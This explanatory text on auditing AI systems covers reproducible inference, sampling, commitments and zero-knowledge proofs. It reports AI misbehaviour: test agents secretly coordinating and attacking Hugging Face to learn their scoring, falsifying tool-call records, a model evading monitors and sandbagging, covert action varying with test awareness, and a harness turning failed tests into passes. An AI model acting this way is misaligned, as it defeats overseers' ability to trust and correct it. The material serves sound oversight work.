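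The grade is the minimum of the parts' scores because a dishonest party can exploit whichever part is weakest. Even if a regulator appoints an excellent auditor, the grade is 0 if that auditor runs the audited company's model on the agent's own account of events, a weakness that an average would hide.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so audits with the same overall grade can differ widely in how often they catch faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often different audits would catch and report a fault, using assumed values rather than measurements. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the rate for the hardest kind of fault ranged from zero to 52%. They suggest that audits of safety-critical systems should reach at least 3 for appointment, 2 for shared software and 3 for evidence. In their model, an audit with exactly those grades catches 51% of the hardest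 faults, while one with grades of 2, 3 and 2 catches 77%. They treat the suggested minimums as placeholders until someone measures real audits, and they require auditors to publish all three grades as well as the lowest.

Evidence can receive a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that stored hashes of web pages and found that 74 of its readings had stopped at the same size limit, about 8 megabytes. The hashes of those readings were correct but covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

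### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents had found a way to share a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, could establish in six days on OpenAI's premises.

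OpenAI gave the researchers two main sets of records. One was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They could request more data and interview staff, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model behind most of the activity.

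The researchers reconstructed the incident from these records. About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The board became active on 8 July and the attack began on 11 July. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the researchers estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

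The first 285 or so transcripts could easily have left out agents that used the board without attacking anyone, because OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any contact with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts were missing pieces or broke off early.

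Zhao recommends this kind of comparison between two records, but here both records came from OpenAI. The dates were checked against one outside source, Hugging Face, which reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The transcripts match that date.

METR could not settle several questions about the records' integrity. OpenAI says that agents had gained administrator rights over the server by 19 July, and it copied the board on the 20th. The researchers saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, though they can't rule it out. They also estimate that agents had falsified the record of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were all small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering might not have been visible in a transcript. If a checkpoint of the board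 or the transcripts had been sent to an outside party every hour, the researchers could have tested for later edits, but not for entries that were false when the system wrote them.

Another weakness was that the researchers relied on AI agents to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word pieces that language models process. These analysis agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one graph. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them.

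On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, this investigation would probably score 2 for appointment, since METR is a separate organisation and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It would score 1 for evidence, because OpenAI could have edited the records, and no more than 1 for shared software wherever the conclusions rest on the analysis agents. The overall grade would be 1 at best. These low scores match the weaknesses METR reports, though they seem harsh for an investigation that told the public far more than it would otherwise have known.

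### Whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable log

METR's count of messages comes from the message board. Its conclusion that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored depends much more on the agents' chains of thought. A developer can hash and sign this text like any other log, and an auditor can then confirm that nobody has edited it. But only the model writes the text, and the model may leave out considerations that affected what it did. Mythos Preview apparently left out much of its awareness that it was being tested.

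OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of overseeing agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the model's reasoning contains incriminating information when it misbehaves. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports.

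OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It also notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The results don't establish that Astra conceals its reasoning in ordinary use.

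Because of the decrease, if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, an auditor can conclude less from that with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The decrease has much less effect on what an auditor can infer from suspicious passages. If an agent writes that it is about to exceed its permissions, and the record of its tool calls shows that it then did so, the passage is still useful evidence of why. OpenAI says that the results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

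## Re-running the system to reproduce a result

Suppose a drive log records that the braking network received a gap of 38 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, and commanded braking of 5.2 metres per second squared. An auditor who has the weights can run the network on those two inputs and check whether it gives the same command. This can expose an entry that was already false when it was written, which a hash chain can't do, but it doesn't show whether the gap was really 38 metres.

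The auditor has to decide in advance how closely the results must agree, because that determines what a match can support.

| What the auditor compares | Claim that a match supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of the output | These weights and this software give exactly this output for this input | Whether the output was right |
| The output, allowing small differences | The output came from the claimed system or something very close to it | Any change small enough to stay within the tolerance |
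| A statistic over many runs | The system fails about as often as the developer reported | Where any particular output came from |

If a developer reports that its chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests, an auditor who sends 1,000 such requests should expect about 10 failures. If the reported rate is correct, the count would vary by chance between 4 and 16 in about 96% of such tests, so 14 failures would be consistent with the developer's report, but 40 would not.

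### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next. The server then usually picks a token partly at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the server always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

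In practice, re-running a model on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

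When a language model's output differs between runs, the cause is rarely that a graphics processor's parallel workers combined a sum in a different order. Thinking Machines points out that a language model hardly ever needs operations whose order can vary in this way to produce text. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same bits every time.

The batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, varies with how many people are using the server. When there are many requests, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself, but when there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding errors. If two tokens have almost the same score, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then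 continues from a different text. A customer can't see how many other people are using the server, so the answers seem to vary at random.

The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, to combine contributions from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary attention kernel might split them into four groups of 250, but use a different number of groups when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

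The new kernels also made the server slower. A smaller model answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds after some work on the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimise the kernels, and matrix multiplication alone lost only about 20% of its speed.

Within a year, vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, offered their own deterministic modes. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both modes still produced mismatched scores in tests that varied the batch size and other conditions, such as how the server split a long prompt and whether it reused stored results from an earlier one. An auditor should therefore test such a mode by sending the same prompts under light and heavy load. Other designs try to avoid the slow kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text normally,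 recomputes the tokens in batches of a fixed shape, and rolls back if any token differs. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding every batch to the same shape.

### Recomputing the same bits

A developer may not need to change the server. In a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) examined unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Both were deterministic, giving the same bits whenever the conditions were the same, but not invariant, since they often gave different bits when the conditions changed. An auditor can therefore reproduce the bits if the developer has recorded the conditions, of which Cankaya lists five.

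| What the developer must record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, in the number format that the server used | Changing the number format had one of the largest effects on the results |
| The model of graphics processor | An A100 and an H100 gave different results, but two A100s rented from different companies gave identical ones |
| Software versions and any custom kernels | Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing |
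| How the developer divided the model among processors | Dividing single operations can change the order of addition, but placing whole layers on different processors did not change the results |
| The batch size at every step | It affects which kernel the software chooses |

These five items are enough to recompute the scores for a given text. To reproduce a complete answer, the auditor also needs the random seed (the number that fixes the server's random choices), the temperature and other sampling settings, and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer. For an agent, the auditor also needs every tool response.

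Recording the batch size adds only one whole number per step. In Cankaya's experiments, the content of the other requests never affected the result, but in some systems it does. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, and found that one 8-bit format changed those numbers by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch, because the software set its rounding scale from the whole batch. To reproduce such a result, an auditor would need the whole batch, which might contain other customers' data.

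The auditor may not need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision of four NVIDIA graphics processors, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. When one attention block of a small language model processed 4,000 tokens on an A100, the program matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. It also matched a complete pass through the model on the A100, though with shorter texts. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

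There were exceptions:

- Some kernels for models stored in integer formats do add partial results in the order in which they arrive. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different results on repeated runs for this reason. So did one version of Qwen 3 8B, until Cankaya switched to another kernel.
- On the H100, with texts shorter than about 250 tokens, NVIDIA's software sometimes picks a proprietary kernel that the imitation program can't reproduce. In one test, 37.9% of the numbers from one operation differed. That kernel is deterministic, so an auditor with an H100 could still repeat the calculation.
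- The experiments did not cover training or processors from other manufacturers.

Exactness matters most when the auditor suspects that the developer is hiding something. A developer might add secret requests to a batch and report only the official ones. If the larger batch changes the rounding errors, the auditor's recomputation won't match, which exposes the false report. But batch size doesn't always change the rounding errors. It no longer affected how the model processed a prompt once texts were longer than about 4,000 tokens. When the model was writing an answer, batches of four and five sometimes gave the same bits, so a match there wouldn't rule out a hidden fifth request. Batch-invariant kernels make the calculation easier to repeat, but they also remove this evidence because the results no longer depend on batch size.

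### Accepting small differences

Many developers don't record all these conditions, and a customer comparing several providers can't expect them to use the same processors. The alternative is to recompute the output and accept small differences.

One such method, TOPLOC, has the server save a fingerprint made from the 128 largest internal values in the model's last layer. A verifier runs the model over the finished text and checks that its own values are close enough to those in the fingerprint. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model partly on untrusted computers and using TOPLOC to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a verifier can process all the tokens at once, whereas the server had to produce them one by one.

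Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, object that such a fingerprint shows only that the text and the model's internal values are consistent with each other. A dishonest provider could write any answer, run the correct model over it, and submit a valid fingerprint. They also found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses minor changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits.

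Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, the auditor can generate the same random numbers. Suppose the auditor's calculation favours token $\hat t$ but the record contains token $t^*$. The discrepancy is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

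where $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ its random number and $T$ the temperature. If the tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. A discrepancy of 0.02 could easily be a rounding error, but a discrepancy of 4 would be hard to explain that way. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly when the provider is honest, so the auditor averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

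The table shows how often a faulty run had a higher average than an honest one, for the model that Karvonen and colleagues found hardest. Guessing would give 50%.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 83% | 98% | 100% |
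| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 53% | 62% | 77% |

With false alarms limited to 1%, the test could not detect the temperature change at all, even with 10,000 tokens. Honest servers with different processors produced such different results that the auditor had to accept a wide range of them. When the provider and the verifier used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this fault.

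A large discrepancy doesn't prove dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature zero to avoid needing seeds. One company's results were close to the reference, and another's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two used an older template for turning a conversation into a prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Bugs can also cause large discrepancies. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed one that had gone undetected for weeks and made its model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

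A tolerance also lets a dishonest developer deviate slightly without being caught. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes another method of this kind and states that it does not cover a deviation within the tolerance or in a layer that the verifier never selects. If one token in a hundred has two acceptable choices, somebody who controls the server could encode one bit in each of those tokens and hide 1,250 bytes in a million tokens. That is enough for a password, but too little to steal a large model's weights in any reasonable time. Cankaya also re-ran an A100's calculations on an H100 without the imitation program. Misstating the attention software changed the results five to ten times as much as changing the processor did, but the effect of misstating the batch size could not be distinguished from the difference between the processors.

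Token-DiFR averages over 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, so it tests a batch of answers as a whole and may miss a small alteration to one answer. It also requires the model's weights. Anyone can therefore use it to check a provider of an open model, but only an auditor with white-box access can use it on a closed one.

### How many records to re-run

Re-running every request would be expensive, so auditors take a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the auditor re-runs $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

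$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

- If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 95%.
- If 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same probability.
- If one record in a million is false, 300 checks find it with a probability of 0.03%. To reach 95%, the auditor would need about three million.

The sample size needed to detect falsified records hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. About 30 server processors could do it in a day, even if imitating the graphics processor takes ten times as much computation. This sample would be enough to expose a developer that falsifies 0.1% of its records, whether it handles a million requests a day or a billion.

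The formula assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If a tolerance-based check catches only half the false records, the auditor needs 600 checks instead of 300. If the check also flags 1% of honest records, 300 checks of an honest developer will produce about three false alarms. A mismatch in an exact recomputation is much stronger evidence, although a mistake in the recorded software version would also cause one.

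Some sampled records will be impossible to re-run, perhaps because nobody saved the batch size. A dishonest developer could deliberately make false records impossible to re-run. The auditor should decide how many such records to accept before drawing the sample, and report them separately.

Random sampling works well for checking claims about normal practice, such as that customers get the model they pay for, but badly for checking claims that something never happened. An auditor investigating a crash should re-run every braking command from the seconds before it, rather than a random sample of 300 from the whole year.

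### Re-running an agent

Agents are harder to re-run because much of what determines their behaviour is outside the model. If an auditor gives the email agent in Zhao's example the same instruction a month later, the files it summarised or the web page it consulted may have changed. The first run also changed the state of its tools. The mail system has already sent the original message, and a careless re-run would send it again. The developer may also have retired the model, in which case nobody can repeat the run unless the developer has kept the weights and the software.

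Small differences also accumulate. If each step independently has a 98% chance of matching the original, a run of 100 steps will match in full only about 13% of the time.

Record-and-replay removes some of these difficulties. While the agent works, its software saves everything that could differ in a later run, including tool responses, clock readings, random numbers and the model's outputs. During a replay, each tool call returns the saved response, so the agent doesn't fetch a new web page or send another email. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this to AI agents and treats the model as the only component that may not repeat exactly. It therefore reports the share of actions that match the original run instead of claiming an exact replay. A model run on a local machine with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, did replay exactly.

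An auditor can stop differences from accumulating by checking each step separately. At step 40, for example, the auditor gives the model the recorded history up to that point and checks whether it chooses the recorded action. For step 41, the auditor uses the recorded history again, even if the model chose something else at step 40. This method can't show what would have followed from that different choice, because no tool ever responded to it.

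The saved responses may also be false. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a modified harness changed failed software test results to passes. A replay would have fed the model the same false results and produced a perfect match.

### Re-running training

An auditor who re-runs a model and gets the same outputs still can't tell how the developer trained it. A developer might claim that it left a safety test's questions out of the training data, or that nobody planted a backdoor. To test such a claim by re-running, the auditor has to repeat at least part of the training.

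In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, along with the order of the data and the settings. (Engineers call these snapshots checkpoints, but they are unrelated to the checkpoints of a log.) The auditor starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones within a tolerance. Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, uses similar records to test claims about which data the developer trained on.

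For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, one training snapshot takes up 2 terabytes and a thousand take up 2 petabytes, not counting the extra data the training program needs to resume. Repeating 10 of the 1,000 intervals takes about 1% of the original computation, but if the developer used tampered data in only one interval, the auditor has a 1% chance of picking it. Critics of proof-of-learning also showed that a cheat could skip the claimed training and exploit the check's tolerance to forge snapshots that passed.

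*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a 2024 conference paper, describes a method meant to reproduce a training run exactly. The auditor repeats the whole training with the same data and random numbers. The developer also supplies a log of how its processor rounded, so that the auditor can reproduce the rounding on a different processor. Both store their weights in a Merkle tree. If the results differ, they use a binary search over the stored weights to find the step where the two runs diverged, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million training steps.

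This makes disputes easy to settle, but the auditor has to repeat the whole training run, which hardly any auditor could afford for a frontier model. Training is also harder to repeat exactly than inference, because some common training operations add up partial results in the order they arrive. Deterministic versions exist, but one that Thinking Machines mentions needs 40% more computation. If everything matches, the auditor must still compare the hash of the final snapshot with that of the deployed weights, since the developer could have trained the model further afterwards.

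### Reproducible results that are wrong

A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. If a developer's scoring program counts an empty reply as a refusal, a chatbot whose server crashed on half the dangerous requests will look safer than it is, and an auditor who re-runs the program on the same replies will get the same wrong score. A model that saw the test questions in training will also repeat its inflated score. A model like o3, which acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned being tested, may look safer than it is every time someone repeats the test.

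An auditor should run the developer's test once unchanged and then modify it. The auditor can write a new scoring program without looking at the old one, reword the requests in the test and add new ones. If a chatbot refused 99% of the original dangerous requests but refuses only 80% when the auditor rewords them, the developer's figure was accurate for the original wording, but it doesn't support a claim about dangerous requests in general.

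## Building an evidence package that can be checked without the developer

An auditor who re-runs a random sample of a developer's records needs the model's weights and needs the developer to produce the records the auditor picks. Cryptography can remove one or both of these needs. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they require, and some only replace trust in the developer with trust in a chip maker or a public service.

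### Commit, challenge, open

Suppose a developer has a million recorded answers from its chatbot and claims that one particular model produced them all. The basic protocol has four steps:

1. The developer commits to the records by arranging them in a Merkle tree and sending the auditor the root.
2. The auditor picks 300 records at random and sends the developer their numbers. This message is the challenge.
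3. The developer opens the commitment at those places. It hands over the 300 records, each with the 20 hashes that connect it to the root.
4. The auditor recomputes the hashes and re-runs the records.

The developer must commit to the records before learning which 300 will be checked, because otherwise it would only have to make those 300 genuine. If 1% of the records are false, the 300 checks have about a 5% chance of finding none of them. The same protocol works for the entries of a log, the documents in a training set or the numbers in a weight file.

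*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a single answer. The developer commits to the weights and to the activation of every unit during one run. The auditor picks a random output unit, then a random unit that feeds into it, and continues back to the input. For each unit on this path, the developer opens the weights and activations that enter the unit's sum, and the auditor recomputes the sum. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original. It is much weaker against targeted tampering. If somebody falsifies one unit in a layer of 4,000, a single random path may have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing through it. The method also reveals the opened weights to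 the auditor.

The transcript of an interactive audit is poor evidence for anyone else, because a second auditor can't tell whether the first chose the challenge at random or agreed on it with the developer beforehand. The developer also has to be available to answer the challenge.

### Removing the auditor's message

The Fiat–Shamir method, which two cryptographers described in the 1980s, lets the developer compute the challenge itself from the commitment:

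$$\text{challenge} = H(\text{root},\ \text{claim})$$

A fixed rule turns this hash into 300 record numbers. The developer can't predict the hash before committing to the root, and anyone can recompute it later. The root, the opened records and their hashes fit into one package, so the audit becomes non-interactive.

But the developer can now redraw the sample. If the 300 numbers select any false records, it can add a space to the end of one, which changes the root and therefore the whole sample. Each draw has about a 5% chance of missing every false record, so the developer needs about 20 draws on average, and the auditor sees only the last one. A 5% chance of a miss may be acceptable when the auditor draws the sample once, but it gives almost no protection when the developer can redraw. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measured an attack of this kind on evidence about GPT-2, a small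 language model from 2019, and each draw took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

More checks make redrawing harder. The table assumes that 1% of the records are false and that each draw takes 12.5 milliseconds.

| Checks | Chance of missing every false record | Average number of draws until a miss | Time on one laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.9% | 20 | A quarter of a second |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 5 minutes |
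| 3,000 | 1 in 12 trillion | 12 trillion | 4,900 years |
| 6,900 | $2^{-100}$ | $10^{30}$ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

Even 3,000 checks aren't enough, since a million such machines could find a sample with no false records in under two days. Cryptographers therefore aim for a probability of about $2^{-100}$ that a sample misses every false record. If only 0.1% of the records are false, reaching that level takes about 69,000 checks.

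Lim and Yong instead recommend randomness that the developer can't influence. The developer registers its commitment with an outside party at, say, noon, and the challenge comes from a random number that a public service publishes at one o'clock. The developer then gets only one draw, so 300 checks again leave a 5% chance of a miss.

This works only if the outside party accepts just one commitment for each set of records. Otherwise the developer could register 20 versions before one o'clock and later present one that passed. The developer also mustn't be able to choose which hour's random number to use, or get a new one by reporting that an upload failed. It could still refuse to open its records after seeing an unfavourable challenge, so the rules must state in advance how a refusal will be treated.

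### Proofs that catch a single error

Sampling works badly when one false step is enough to change the result. In their largest experiment, Lim and Yong split a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces. The developer's software proved the first and last pieces, which connect the run to the prompt and the answer, and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 pieces in between is false, the sample has a 1.9% chance of including it.

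A full cryptographic proof avoids this problem by spreading any error so widely that almost every random check hits it. Much of the work in a neural network consists of long sums, and a technique called sumcheck proves that a sum is right. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. (Anybody could add four numbers, but the method is the same for a billion.) It places them at the corners of a square and finds a formula that passes through all four:

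$$f(x,y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy$$

This gives $f(0,0)=2$, $f(0,1)=3$, $f(1,0)=5$ and $f(1,1)=7$. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The developer adds up the two values of $y$ and sends the resulting line, $5+7x$. The auditor checks that its values at $x=0$ and $x=1$ add up to 17.
2. The auditor picks a random $x$, say 10, where the line gives 75. The developer now has to show that $f(10,0)+f(10,1)=75$, and sends the line $32+11y$. The auditor checks that $32+43=75$.
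3. The auditor picks a random $y$, say 4, where this line gives 76. The developer opens its commitment at the point $(10,4)$, and the auditor confirms that $f(10,4)=76$.

Suppose the developer had claimed a total of 18. In the first step it would have needed a false line whose two values add up to 18, such as $5+8x$. At $x=10$ this gives 85 instead of 75, so the developer would have had to defend another false claim in the second step, and the opening in the third would have exposed it. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so the false claim goes undetected only if the auditor happens to pick that point. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this practically never happens.

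For a sum of a billion terms, the auditor needs about 30 such rounds, though the developer still has to process every term. The developer can generate the auditor's random numbers with Fiat–Shamir, because nearly every draw would reveal a false claim, which makes it impractical to keep redrawing until one doesn't. Opening a commitment at a point like $(10,4)$, which isn't one of the original corners, requires a more complex commitment than a Merkle tree of the four numbers. That commitment accounts for a good part of the computation such proofs require.

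### From a neural network to a proof

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the building blocks that most proofs of inference share. One unit of the braking network, $\max(0,\; 0.83\,v - 0.41\,p + 0.07)$, shows how they fit together.

1. Round the numbers. These proofs work with whole numbers, so the developer counts in hundredths, and the unit becomes $\max(0,\; 83v - 41p + 7)$.
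2. Write the calculation as constraints, which are equations that a correct run must satisfy. Here one constraint is $z = 83v - 41p + 7$. With a closing speed of 20 and a gap of 38, $z$ is 109.
3. Handle the rest with lookup tables. Replacing a negative total with zero is awkward to express through addition and multiplication, so the developer publishes a table of all permitted pairs, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (109, 109). A lookup argument proves that every pair in the run appears in the table. Tables also replace the exponentials in a transformer.
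4. Run the network, record every intermediate value, and commit to these values as well as to the weights.
5. Prove that the committed values satisfy all the constraints, using sumcheck and the lookup argument.
6. The auditor verifies the proof against the input, the output and the commitment to the weights.

Compilers can do much of the translation. *ZKTorch* (2025) covers 61 common kinds of network layer, proves each basic operation separately and merges the results into one short proof.

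These systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so different numbers can count as the same. If the prime were 101, a developer could report the unit's total as 8 when it was really 109. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that no quantity in the constraints can grow large enough to wrap around like this.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals. This requires extra masking, which some fast systems, including Sable, leave out. Solberg estimates that an attacker could recover a secret model's weights from about 20,000 unmasked proofs from that model, and so recommends the current version of Sable for models whose weights are public.

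### Speed and size

ZKML (2024) took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. zkLLM (2024) proved one pass of a 2,048-token text through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on one graphics processor. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was 185 times as fast as ZKML. ZkAudit (2024) extended such proofs to audits. The developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves its answers to an auditor's questions about them.

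These systems proved one pass through the model, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. DeepProve does this for small models at up to 174 tokens a minute, and an auditor can verify the proof in 1 to 4 seconds.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
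|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | One pass of 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | By default, the one token that follows a text of 1,024 | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
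| Seal, Then Sample (2026) | Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 pieces of a run of at most 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds | 4.6 MB | No |

The rows aren't directly comparable because they differ in hardware, security level and the amount proved. The figures for Anthropic's FlashProve come from Solberg, whose own system competes with it. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and an answer that the server cuts short still passes. Sable covers every token, the decision to stop and the random choices. The Sable proof in the table takes 19 seconds to verify, and Lim and Yong's takes 46 seconds. The fastest figure for a large model in the comparison by Xia and colleagues is 53 tokens per second, but it comes from a company blog post that wasn't peer reviewed.

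A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At public prices, proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so an auditor could have 300 sampled answers of that length proved for about $19.

Short texts take a long time to prove relative to their length, because much of the work depends on the size of the model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), making a text eight times as long multiplied the proving time for GPT-2 by only about 1.8. Lim and Yong take advantage of this by combining 12 requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds instead of an estimated 1,188 for separate proofs. But all 12 requests share one random sample of pieces, so the auditor gets one chance to catch a cheat instead of 12.

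Proofs about training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, without proving the training steps. This proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, though that time is the sum of separately measured operations, not the duration of a complete run.

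### What a proof of inference establishes

A valid proof shows that some set of weights matches this commitment and makes this whole-number version of the network produce exactly this output from this input and random seed. For the braking network, the auditor would learn that the committed weights turn a gap of 38 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second into a particular command. The auditor wouldn't learn whether the gap was really 38 metres, or whether the network brakes hard enough at other gaps. Answering the second question requires a proof certificate of the kind Marabou produces.

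As with any published hash, someone still has to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model on sale, and that customers don't get different answers when nobody requests a proof. Lim and Yong add that a server could answer a customer using the ordinary floating-point model and later construct the proof from the whole-number version.

The whole-number version doesn't always match the original. In Solberg's tests, the version of Qwen2.5 that Sable proves had the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. An early version of Lim and Yong's software rounded a small model so coarsely that it wrote nonsense, and a proof of that output would still have been valid. An auditor should therefore ask for safety test results from the whole-number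 version itself.

The constraints also need an audit. Lim and Yong concede that their constraints allow a range of values in one kind of operation, and they haven't shown that every permitted value leads to the same answer. They also generated their own setup parameters for the tests. Whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs, so a real deployment would need parameters from a procedure that outsiders can trust. Sable's commitments use hash functions and need no secret setup.

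### Running the audit inside protected hardware

Attested execution is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor performs the ordinary calculation and signs a statement about it. *Attestable Audits*, introduced in the first section, sets out the procedure:

1. A sealed-off part of a processor starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that includes the program's hash and the key.
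2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement. The developer then encrypts the model with the key, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions.
3. The sealed-off part decrypts everything, runs the tests and publishes only a single overall result, with its attestation, in a public log.

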